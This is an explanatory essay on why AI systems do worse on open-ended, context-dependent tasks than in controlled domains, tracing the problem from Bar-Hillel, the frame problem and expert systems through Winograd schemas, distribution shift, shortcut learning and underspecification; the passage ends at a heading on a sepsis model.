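# Why AI does worse where context decides the meaning and success cannot be fully specified

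## What separates a controlled domain from an open one

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do best at games, mathematics and computer code that comes with tests, where the inputs are bounded and somebody has specified what counts as success before the work begins. They do much worse where the meaning of a request depends on unstated context, where norms change, or where people can recognise a good result but cannot define one beforehand. The rule-based programs of the 1960s already showed this pattern. Researchers still disagree about what causes it and whether it will last.

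A *controlled domain* is a setting with bounded inputs and stable success conditions that someone has written down in advance. An *open-ended task* is one for which nobody can list all the success conditions beforehand. A *specification* is an explicit statement of what counts as success, and it may be a rule, a test, a reward or a client's brief. A *verifier* is a procedure that automatically decides whether an answer is correct. Examples include unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one, and proof checkers, which confirm every step of a formal proof. Chess is a controlled domain and choosing what to research next is an open-ended task, but a lot of paid work mixes the two. For example, a tax adviser follows written law and also has to guess what the client forgot to mention.

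### Language models and agents

Most of these systems are large language models. Developers first train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Each error leads to a small adjustment of those numbers, and this is how the network acquires grammar, facts, styles and a good deal of reasoning. To write, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats the process with the longer text. After this first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The score can come from people, another model or, in training with verifiable rewards, a verifier.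 Because reinforcement learning requires a score, which text prediction does not, the difference between controlled and open work matters during training as well as in use.

An *agent* is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it act. The scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results as text and repeats the cycle until the task ends. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an agent as the model and its scaffold together. An agent's score therefore depends on both, and a clumsy scaffold can give a good model a low score.

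### Four properties that people run together

Words like "messy", "fuzzy" and "real-world" usually bundle several properties of a task. Four of them matter here, and they can vary separately.

One is how far meaning depends on **context outside the input**. "Nice work, as always" is praise from one colleague and an insult from another, and the words alone do not settle which. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives this a mathematical form. Let X be the input, Y the output that somebody wants, and C the context that bears on Y but is missing from X. The "reliability ceiling" of the task is

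R = I(X;Y) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the wanted output before anyone reads the input, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. Processing cannot create information that the input lacks, so no model of any size can exceed R. Majumdar then splits the shortfall in two, 1 − R = δᵣ + δᵤ. The term δᵣ covers context that exists and that someone could supply, such as a codebase or a user's preferences. The term δᵤ covers context with no fixed value, because the right answer depends on the reader, the moment or taste.

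Suppose a client will choose one of eight logo designs, and to an outsider all eight seem equally likely, so the uncertainty is three bits. The brief rules out half the designs, which removes one bit, so R is 1/3. The company's style guide would rule out half of the remaining four, but nobody attached it, so δᵣ is 1/3. The last third depends on a preference the client has not formed yet, so no document would resolve it.

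The theorem explains less about AI than it may seem to, because its ceiling applies to anyone who sees only X, including a freelance designer with the same brief. If people do better, it is because they already know more of C or ask for it, and only experiments can show how often that happens. The ceiling also depends on how finely one distinguishes outputs. Majumdar treats all programs that satisfy the same specification as equivalent, which is how the ceiling for code reaches 1. If a client would be happy with any of thirty logos, those logos should also count as equivalent, which would raise the ceiling for logos.

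Domains also differ in whether anyone can **state success in advance**. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) offers a test drawn from work on Terminal Bench, a set of tasks for agents that operate a computer by typed commands. Two experts read a task's description and each write a verifier. If the task is well specified, any solution that passes one verifier will pass the other. Bercovich would reject a task such as "make this game more fun", since no program can grade it. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes a difficulty besides vagueness. An open-ended request can have many valid answers, each of which satisfies some parts of the request and neglects others, and a single pass or fail doesn't record which parts were satisfied.

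How much a task depends on context is separate from how fully its success can be specified. A tax return depends on the filer's own records, but the law defines what a correct one contains. A comedian may know everything about the audience and still be unable to specify what will make a joke funny. A task can also become more controlled. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that preparation can make checking easy, as with an answer key for a competition problem or a thorough set of test cases for a program. Some tasks seem open only because nobody has done that preparation yet.

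Domains also differ in the **stability of the standard**. Tax law is explicit, but it changes, so even a complete specification can go out of date. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made stability central to his 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, arguing that AI does well when the rules and possible payoffs are known and stable, and has more trouble when rules are unclear or may change. The blog Performative Bafflement objects that the book came out before GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and ignores even the systems that existed when it appeared. That is a fair complaint about Gigerenzer's forecast of where people will keep an advantage, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between stable and unstable standards.

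The last property is **how soon feedback comes**. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second. Success is fairly easy to define, but finding out whether the diet benefits the general population would take years. Speed matters because a learner improves by trying again. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), argued that a system can practise a task only if it can start afresh, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward for good ones. Feedback can also be missing during the work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes 100 tasks based on real research papers. In 30 of them, the agent has an explicit target, such as a number to beat. In the other 70, nothing in the environment indicates whether it is making progress.

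The table rates five tasks on these properties. A moderation decision here means a platform's choice whether to remove a post.

| Task | Context outside the input | Success conditions in advance | Stability of the standard | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chess game | None | Complete | Fixed | By the end of the game |
| A function with unit tests | Little | Nearly complete | Fixed until requirements change | Seconds |
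| A logo for a client | Much | Partial (size, colours, file format) | Moves with fashion and the client's mind | Days from the client, years from the public |
| A moderation decision | Much | Partial (a written policy) | Changes often | Days if someone appeals, otherwise often none |
| A research direction | Much | Almost none | Shifts with the field | Months to years |

These are rough judgements, and the one for code is a little generous. *SpecGuard* (2026) analyses 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, in which the tests conflict with the task description. In 51 of them (15%), no requirement in the description settles the disputed behaviour. Tests therefore sometimes enforce behaviour that the description doesn't ask for, though the share across the whole benchmark will be lower because all 349 tasks were problem cases to begin with.

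The domains in the lower rows are open in different ways. A moderator usually has a written rule but too little context to apply it, while a scientist choosing a topic may know the field thoroughly but have no rule to follow. A remedy for one problem, such as showing a moderation system the whole conversation around a post, may not help with the other.

### Three meanings of "performance degrades"

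People who say that AI gets worse on open-ended work may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The plainest sense of "worse" is a **lower score**, meaning that the same system succeeds less often on open-ended tasks than on controlled ones. To show this, a researcher needs results on both kinds of task, matched for length and difficulty and scored on comparable scales. Comparable scales are hard to get because a 60% pass rate on unit tests and a 60% acceptance rate from clients measure different things.

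A stronger claim is that AI falls further behind skilled people on open-ended tasks than on controlled ones. Suppose a model scores 90 on controlled tasks where professionals score 95, and 50 on open-ended tasks where professionals score 55. Both scores drop by 40 points and the gap stays at 5, so the open-ended tasks are harder for everyone. To show that the gap widens, a study needs skilled people who attempt the same tasks with the same information, and graders who do not know who produced which work.

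Comparison with people is necessary because a change that makes a task harder for them can make it easier for a machine. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found this in a small experiment. In the original task, an AI agent or a person had to search a set of folders to find out how many tasks the best agent completed "according to the AR report". In a messier version, the researchers replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and stopped mentioning the report in the question. People's average time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", missed the file because its name was "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more broadly. The experiment covered only one task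 and one old model.

The third meaning is **less ability to notice failure**. A system that fails a fifth of the time but presents every answer with the same assurance may do more harm than one that fails half the time and flags its failures. Measuring this ability requires recording whether each answer was correct and how much doubt the system expressed, for example through a stated probability, a request for help or a refusal to answer. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Controlled domains can make a system seem better at noticing failure than it is, because a coding agent can find its mistakes by running tests. A fair comparison would also measure how well the agent detects errors in its code without access to the tests.

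### What else can lower a score

Two sets of tasks often differ in more than openness. Length is the most common confounder, meaning another difference that could produce the same result. Kwa and colleagues rated their software and research tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", several of which restate the properties above: partly hidden scoring rules, a changing environment, no way to check an answer midway, and a need to seek out information. The messier tasks also tended to take people longer, and agents fail more on long tasks of any kind, so a raw comparison of messy and tidy tasks mixes two effects. After allowing for length, the researchers still found that each extra point of messiness went with a fall of about 8% in the average success rate.

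That is decent evidence of a lower score, with some limits. The researchers picked factors they expected to trouble the agents of the time, which probably exaggerates the effect. Their tasks were also fairly tidy, averaging 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and never exceeding 8, while they rated writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. The disadvantage did not grow over time. On tasks of under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

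**Weak tools and poor perception** can look like poor judgement. METR expresses ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, and gave poor perception as one reason. Clicking through a form can be a fully controlled task, but a model that misreads the screen will still fail it. The scaffold also affects performance. Kwa and colleagues found that effort spent on getting the best out of a model can make a very large difference, and they had spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of two models and very little on the others.

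Unfamiliar file types cause similar trouble in office and design work. An agent that cannot open a layered image file will deliver a bad logo, however good its design judgment. An agent can also fail a task in a familiar format, for example by putting a dollar sign in a field where the verifier accepts only a bare number. Bercovich thinks such a task measures little besides compliance with a format.

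The hardest confounder to remove is missing information that a person would also lack. When METR tested agents on issues from its own code, skilled outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Bercovich suggests adding the disputed fact to the instructions and rerunning the task, a check that applies well beyond code. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, the original version was testing whether the agent knew that fact.

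Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons at an 80% success rate and found that those extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer than those for work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. That may explain a large part of it, but the two sides also differ in the tasks themselves and in how much background the work assumes, so the ratio doesn't show how much of the gap is due to openness. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* is more cautious with its own 100 tasks. It reports the open-ended tasks separately from those with an explicit target and never compares their scores, because the two sets come from different mixes of scientific fields and ask for different kinds of contribution.

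## Rule-based programs and unstated context, 1960 to the 1990s

From the late 1950s to the 1980s, most AI researchers tried to build intelligence by writing explicit facts and rules in a formal language for a computer to combine through logic and search. Frank Rosenblatt, who was building early neural networks, objected that this *symbolic* approach treated specifying the desired behaviour as the easy part, according to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). Work on machine translation soon gave his objection some support.

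### The box in the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation for most of the 1950s when he concluded that full automation at human quality was out of reach. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) based his argument on a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finds it, and is very happy. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" has only two senses, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Any competent reader immediately picks the enclosure, because a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. The story does not give these sizes, and neither did any dictionary or translation program of the time.

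In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for the intelligent readers for whom the text was written. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know already, so even a longer passage may not contain the fact needed to settle the word's meaning.

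Bar-Hillel's colleagues answered that the machine could be given the knowledge. He thought this would take a "universal encyclopedia" and called the idea chimerical. He argued that people know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, and fewer than ten. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all, so a machine would have to infer them too, and nobody had proposed a way to make it draw the same inferences as a person in the same circumstances. This is the stronger part of his argument, because even the larger memories that were sure to come would not provide a method for choosing among endless possible inferences.

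Bar-Hillel conceded that a whole scientific article might contain no such sentences. But as long as they turned up sometimes, a service that promised human-quality translation would need a human editor. He also saw a danger in specialised glossaries, which give a technical word a single translation that is nearly always right in its field. His warning is an early description of confident error, because in the exceptional case the output reads well but is wrong, and nothing alerts the editor.

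Bar-Hillel (1962) restated his forecast more firmly, counting himself in a growing minority who were nearly certain that automatic translation would never approach the work of qualified translators, even for scientific texts. Oettinger (1963), who also worked on machine translation, agreed with the main points of the critique.

### The frame problem

A machine that somehow had all the right facts would still have to keep them up to date. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two founders of logic-based AI, described a difficulty with this that they called the frame problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, an object A is red and stands in a house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Write result(a, s) for the situation that follows when someone performs action a in situation s. Two axioms give the effects of the actions:

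- Colour(x, c, result(Paint(x, c), s))
- Position(x, p, result(Move(x, p), s))

Call the starting situation s₀, the situation after the painting s₁ and the situation after the move s₂. The axiom for painting proves that A is blue in s₁, and the axiom for moving proves that A is in the garden in s₂. But nothing proves that A is still blue in s₂, because neither axiom rules out that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add *frame axioms*, which list what each action leaves alone:

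- Colour(x, c, s) → Colour(x, c, result(Move(x, p), s))
- Position(x, p, s) → Position(x, p, result(Paint(x, c), s))

With M actions and N properties, where each action changes one property, the programmer needs M(N − 1) frame axioms, each stating something obvious. That is 2 here, 190 for ten actions and twenty properties, and 99,900 for a hundred actions and a thousand properties.

A natural remedy is a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence of a change. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because the rule has an open-ended set of exceptions and a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which conclusions can be withdrawn, but these had their own problems. In the "Yale shooting problem" of 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a victim. A simple default logic allows the expected ending, in which the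 victim dies, but it equally allows one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives, because both endings break the default rule the same number of times.

Later formalisms overcame this. The logician Raymond Reiter's version needs just one axiom for each property:

Colour(x, c, result(a, s)) ↔ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ [Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (a = Paint(x, d))]

Reiter's axiom says that an object has a given colour after an action if the action painted it that colour, or if it already had that colour and the action did not paint it. Each property needs one such axiom, so twenty properties need only twenty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved. However, Reiter's axiom is correct only if painting is the sole way to change a colour, and it fails if someone moves an object into a pot of paint. The programmer still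 has to know every cause of change in advance, which is feasible in a controlled domain.

### Deciding what is relevant

Philosophers used the name "frame problem" for the wider problem of how to tell which beliefs to update after an action without checking them all. A robot that stores its beliefs as sentences and takes a cup from a cupboard must update the cup's location, but it can ignore the room temperature. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the robot must update the spoon's location too. It could check every belief after each movement if it had a few dozen, but not if it had as many as a person.

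Most symbolic programs avoided this problem by updating only the facts that an action directly concerned, which was fast but missed the spoon. To do better, the robot must identify which facts are relevant, and that depends on what it is doing. The fact that it can now fill the cup matters if it is making tea, while the bare patch of shelf matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could write rules that match relevant facts to contexts, but the robot could then recognise its context only from features it had already picked out as relevant. Hubert Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts".

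One reply is that people also overlook spoons, so a machine need only do as well as a person with limited time. This lower standard is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how people judge what is relevant as well as they do. Fast retrieval doesn't explain it either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but a reasoner would first have to work out that bananas and mandolins are relevant to its task.

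### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, the best-known symbolic language program, avoided this puzzle by keeping its world tiny. It simulated a robot with one hand and one eye at a table of toy blocks. A person typed commands and questions in English, and the program moved the blocks on a screen, answered, or asked what the person meant. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, blamed the collapse of machine translation research in the 1960s on programs that "didn't know what" they were "talking about".

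SHRDLU interpreted a sentence while parsing it. Each time the grammar identified a phrase, other routines checked whether it made sense and fitted the current scene. Words and facts were small programs that could call one another. To pick up a block, for instance, the program first had to clear the block's top, which set up a new goal, and each goal led to another until the program reached a movement that the hand could make.

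SHRDLU could use context to infer what a pronoun referred to. Suppose a person asks whether there is a block on a green table, and then what colour "it" is. SHRDLU takes "it" to be the block. If the person had asked about a green block on a table, "it" would be the table, because people don't ask for information they have just given. Winograd also listed Bar-Hillel's box in the pen among the problems this approach could handle, since a program could consult facts about the world while choosing a meaning.

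The demonstration used about 200 words, and Winograd had decided beforehand what could matter. He wrote that he had simply declared colour, size and support to be the important facts for SHRDLU to use when referring to objects, and that a wider range of subjects would need much more sophisticated ways of choosing. Suppose the red block belongs to a child who is still playing with it. A person told to "take the red one" may hesitate, but SHRDLU has no concept of ownership. A programmer who added one would have to work out how it affects every existing action.

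Dreyfus (1998) recalled in a lecture the optimism at the time that larger and larger worlds would eventually duplicate human intelligence. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that this hope was mistaken because the world of business or the theatre is a local elaboration of the everyday world that people already share, and joining isolated domains that lack this shared world cannot create it. Winograd came to similar conclusions and by the 1980s was teaching Martin Heidegger's philosophy to computer science students.

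### Expert systems at their edges

Expert systems, the commercial hope of the 1980s, were more practical. Each stored a specialist's knowledge of one field as several hundred if-then rules. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a typical rule, if a blood infection had certain features and had probably entered through the gut, that counted as evidence of a given strength for a particular kind of bacterium. In a blind evaluation that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, outside specialists judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions for ten meningitis cases acceptable. None of the Stanford specialists in the comparison scored above 62.5%.

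MYCIN performed about as well as the experts inside its domain, but it had trouble at the limits of that domain. McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, observed that few expert systems had much general knowledge of the world. If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended, because the diarrhoea also needs urgent treatment. MYCIN gave no warning that its rules didn't cover the case.

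McCarthy expected a doctor to notice the omission, so brittle programs could still be useful. *Common Sense Knowledge*, a part of the same paper, points out that the real situation includes the doctor as well as the patient and the illness, and that MYCIN had no information about what a doctor would do with its advice. In an earlier draft, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), McCarthy concluded that until programs have some common sense, a person must judge whether a program is usable in a given situation. A good score for MYCIN therefore partly reflected the judgment of the people who decided when to consult it.

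### Cyc, the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel ruled out

The most ambitious response to these failures was Cyc, a project the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to enter everyday knowledge by hand in a logical language. Its staff recorded facts that reference books leave out, such as that people stay dead once they die and that a glass of water should be carried upright. In 1986 Lenat and colleagues presented Cyc as a cure for brittleness. They argued that an expert system that ran out of specialist rules could fall back on general knowledge, as a person does, and that with enough of that knowledge Cyc would start to learn more by reading.

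Cyc grew to millions of statements over several decades, and businesses found uses for it, but it never became the general foundation Lenat had hoped for. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes its results as rather unimpressive for the huge resources that went into it. One difficulty was that everyday knowledge contains contradictions. For example, people know that vampires do not exist, but also that Dracula is a vampire. Cyc's engineers handled this by dividing the statements into thousands of separate contexts, each internally consistent. But a program then had to decide which contexts applied to each case, so the problem of relevance remained.

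### Dreyfus and the background

Hubert Dreyfus had argued since 1965 that no collection of facts would be enough. On his account, people follow rules when they are learning to drive or play chess, but experts mostly respond to a situation as a whole, guided by its likeness to many earlier ones. They can do so because they share a background of bodily skills, habits and social practices, and this background stops the regress of contexts in people. A carpenter who picks up a hammer is exercising a skill among tools, purposes and other people, and does not need a theory of hammers. If the background consists of know-how, a list of statements of any length would leave it out.

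The Dreyfuses apply the argument to what children learn by playing with water and sand. AI researchers had tried to write down this "common-sense physics" as a theory, and produced formulas that nobody would expect to find in a child's head. The brothers suggest that perhaps no such theory exists, and the child has simply learned many typical cases and what to do in each.

This reasoning has a gap, because a set of rules might reproduce a skilled person's behaviour even if that person is unaware of following any. Dreyfus could cite decades of failed attempts as evidence that writing such rules is difficult, but they don't prove it impossible. He also underestimated what search could do in chess. He lost to the program Mac Hack in 1967, and a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But the moves and goals of chess are fully specified, so these results have little bearing on his claim about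 everyday situations.

AI researchers of the time rarely answered that claim. Seymour Papert of MIT replied in 1968 with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. The paper dismisses Dreyfus's conclusions as banal, the sort of thing a taxi driver or "my maiden Aunt Agatha" already believes, and attacks the quality of his arguments. Papert also accused humanities departments of cowardice for seeking refuge from the computer in phenomenology, the branch of philosophy Dreyfus drew on. Years later Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI, acknowledged that the published refutations had not addressed Dreyfus's central objection.

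### Rules that run out

Philosophers of language and law had found a limit that applies even to a reader with complete background knowledge. In a 1945 essay, Friedrich Waismann argued that most everyday concepts have *open texture*, meaning that no definition can cover every possible case. A creature might look and behave like a cat and then grow to a gigantic size, or come back to life after dying. Existing usage doesn't settle whether it is still a cat, and a definition that covered this case would leave out others.

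The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to statutes. A rule that forbids vehicles in the park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that lawmakers could not have foreseen every case, so they had not fully decided what they wanted. They meant to protect the quiet of the park, but they had never weighed it against the pleasure of children with toy cars, and somebody has to make that choice when the case comes up. Hart's critic Lon Fuller doubted that even the plain cases are plain unless the reader has the rule's purpose in mind. He asked whether the rule would stop veterans from mounting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial.

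A reader can work out where Bar-Hillel's box is, but whether Hart's toy car counts as a vehicle has no correct answer until someone with authority decides, so further facts about toys and parks may not resolve it. Judges face this difficulty as much as machines do. A rule-based program handles it particularly badly, though, because it applies whatever definition of "vehicle" its programmer wrote and cannot recognise cases that the definition doesn't settle.

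### The Winograd schema test

In his thesis Winograd gave a pair of sentences that differ only in their endings. In both, the city councilmen refuse the women a permit for a demonstration, either because they "feared violence" or because they "advocated revolution". A translator into French must choose between a masculine and a feminine "they", and choosing correctly requires knowing something about councils and revolutionaries. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern turned such pairs into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In one of their examples, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, or too small. Changing that one word changes what "it" refers to, so a program that always picks the noun mentioned first scores exactly 50%. They also looked for sentences that people find easy but that a program couldn't solve by counting which words occur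 together. They wanted to exclude the tricks of conversation programs like ELIZA, which in the 1960s answered any mention of a mother with a remark about the family.

Early results were poor. At a competition in 2016 the best entry resolved 58% of a set of similar pronoun problems, when 90% was needed to reach the next round. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and used a language model to calculate which version was more probable. This method scored about 64% on a standard set of 273 schemas. By the end of 2019 a larger model had reached 90%, close to the human score, after additional training on thousands of similar problems. In 2022 Vid Kocijan and colleagues, who included two of the test's three designers, published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The paper accepted that models had beaten the test but denied that this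 amounted to human common sense.

They had some reason for doubt, because other researchers had found that word associations were enough to answer some of the schemas, and that early models did best on those. This helps explain the 2018 scores, but it doesn't explain the performance of current models well, since they can handle newly written sentences of this kind and have no trouble with the box in the pen.

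Bar-Hillel was therefore wrong to claim that no "imaginable program" could choose the right sense of "pen". He assumed that someone would have to write the encyclopedia and the rules for using it, but the models acquired a working substitute by learning to predict text. Weaver's idea of looking at the neighbouring words was closer to the truth than Bar-Hillel allowed, provided the machine has first been trained on an immense number of other words. The result also counts against the Dreyfuses' suggestion that a network might need a human-like body and human needs in order to generalise as people do, at least for common sense of this kind. Their criticism of hand-written rules stands, since no one wrote rules about trophies and suitcases for these models. Modern arguments for a structural limit still build on the Dreyfuses' wider claim about background.

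A Winograd schema is also a more controlled task than it looks, since it offers two options and its designers kept only sentences whose answer nearly everyone agrees on. In Majumdar's terms, the reliability ceiling was close to 1 from the start, because any adult can answer from the sentence alone. The early programs failed because they lacked general knowledge that countless texts reflect, whereas a client's unspoken taste or the unwritten habits of one office may not appear in any text. The test cannot show how a model would rule on Hart's toy car, which has no agreed answer to score against. Each question also points to the pronoun that needs resolving, so a model can pass without having to notice for itself that something relevant has changed, as the robot with the spoon must.

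## Learned models when the world departs from the training data, 2000s to 2022

The language models that beat the Winograd schemas were built with *machine learning*, which had replaced hand-written rules in much of AI by the 2000s. To build a program that recognises cats, a developer collects photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "not cat" and runs a procedure that adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. The labelled examples serve as the specification in place of written rules, but they define the right answer only for cases similar to them.

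Developers check a model by holding back some of the labelled examples at random and testing it on those. If it gets 950 of 1,000 held-back cases right, its accuracy on further cases from the same source is very probably between 93.5% and 96.5%. This estimate is reliable however the model works inside. But D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that it covers only average performance on data from the training distribution, meaning the same kinds of case in the same proportions. It doesn't extend to another hospital or year. Chess programs largely escape this problem, because the rules never change and a developer can generate as many new positions as training requires.

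### Changes in the cases and changes in the answers

Write x for an input and y for the right answer. The training distribution then has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x)

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. In *covariate shift*, the frequency of each input, P(x), changes, but the probability that each answer is right for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. In *concept drift*, P(y|x) changes over time, so the right answer to the same input changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of asking which team Lionel Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may answer Paris Saint-Germain, when the right answer has become Inter Miami. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution P(x, y), but the narrower sense is more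 useful here.

Suppose a company uses a model to approve or refuse expense claims. The model is right on 95% of ordinary claims but only 40% of claims in foreign currency, which were rare in its training data. While foreign claims make up 1% of the total, its accuracy is

0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 40% ≈ 94%.

Then the company opens an office abroad, and foreign claims rise to 20%:

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 40% = 84%.

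The model treats every claim exactly as it would have before. It was always bad at foreign claims, but there used to be too few of them to affect its average performance.

Suppose a better model gets every claim right, and the finance department then lowers the limit for meals. The new limit reverses the correct decision on 10% of claims, so the model's accuracy drops to 90%. The claims look the same as last week's, so the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, such as a 99% probability that a certain dinner is allowed.

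These failures differ in how easy they are to detect. A monitoring program could detect the surge in foreign claims by comparing new inputs with old ones, without knowing any right answers. Detecting a change in P(y|x) typically takes freshly labelled data, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes, so somebody at the company would have to audit recent decisions. Collecting more old foreign claims would help the model because their labels are still correct, but collecting more old meal claims would only reinforce the mistake because their labels are now wrong.

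A theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 covers both kinds of change. In the form that *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) gives, and for a yes-or-no task, it amounts to

error in use ≤ error on the old distribution + 2d + c.

Here d is the largest change in the probability of any group of inputs, and c is the share of cases whose right answer has changed, measured over the old inputs or the new ones, whichever share is smaller. For the meal limit, the error was zero and the inputs stayed the same, so the bound is c, or 10%, which matches the actual error. For the foreign claims, d is 0.19 and the bound is about 44%, far above the actual error of 16%. The bound is too loose to predict how much a covariate shift will increase the error. But c depends only on the old and new rules, so a developer cannot reduce it by fitting the old examples better.

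### Shortcut learning

A high score on held-back cases also does not show which rule a model has learned, because different rules can give the same answers on every case from the training source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule a *shortcut* if it does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change.

They demonstrated the problem with 4,000 simple images, half showing a star and half a moon. Every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter of its image, and every moon was in one of the other two quarters. The moons were also smaller, so a model could separate the two by shape, position, or number of white pixels. The researchers trained a fully connected network, in which every unit receives signals from all units in the previous layer, and it reached 100% accuracy. When they tested it on 2,000 images with the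 shapes placed anywhere, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about the same as guessing, because it had learned to use position.

A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, scored 100% on both sets. It averages the filter outputs across the image, which makes position hard to use. People expect the answer to depend on shape, but nothing in the 4,000 training images favoured shape over position, so the network's design determined which one it used.

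The researchers planted this shortcut, so the experiment explains the failure but doesn't show how common it is. Natural data contain shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Animals also take shortcuts, as in one maze experiment where rats seemed to distinguish subtle colours by sight but were telling the paints apart by smell.

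### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and their colleagues, most of them at Google, found that two models with the same training data and network design often fail in different ways, so shortcuts don't come only from the data and the design. They call a training process *underspecified* when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-back data but behave differently elsewhere.

For one test, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training, such as the network's starting values. The team also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had already learned from a much bigger image collection, and varied only the last stage of training. They tested all the copies on corrupted versions of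 the ImageNet test photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
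| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 scored nearly the same on the original photographs. On pixelated ones their scores varied more than twenty times as much. A copy's score on the original photographs didn't predict its score on the corrupted ones, so the usual test would have been little help in choosing a copy to handle poor images. But accuracy fell from 75.9% to 19.7%, a much larger change than any difference between copies. Underspecification therefore helps explain why some copies did worse than others, but not why they all did so badly.

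The team found a similar effect in a model for diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random seed of the final stage, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test. Two versions whose probabilities were almost equally well calibrated on familiar cameras also differed markedly in calibration on the new one. The new-camera sample was small, at 287 images, but a clinic could not have used the standard test to tell which versions would do better on the new camera.

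### The Epic sepsis model

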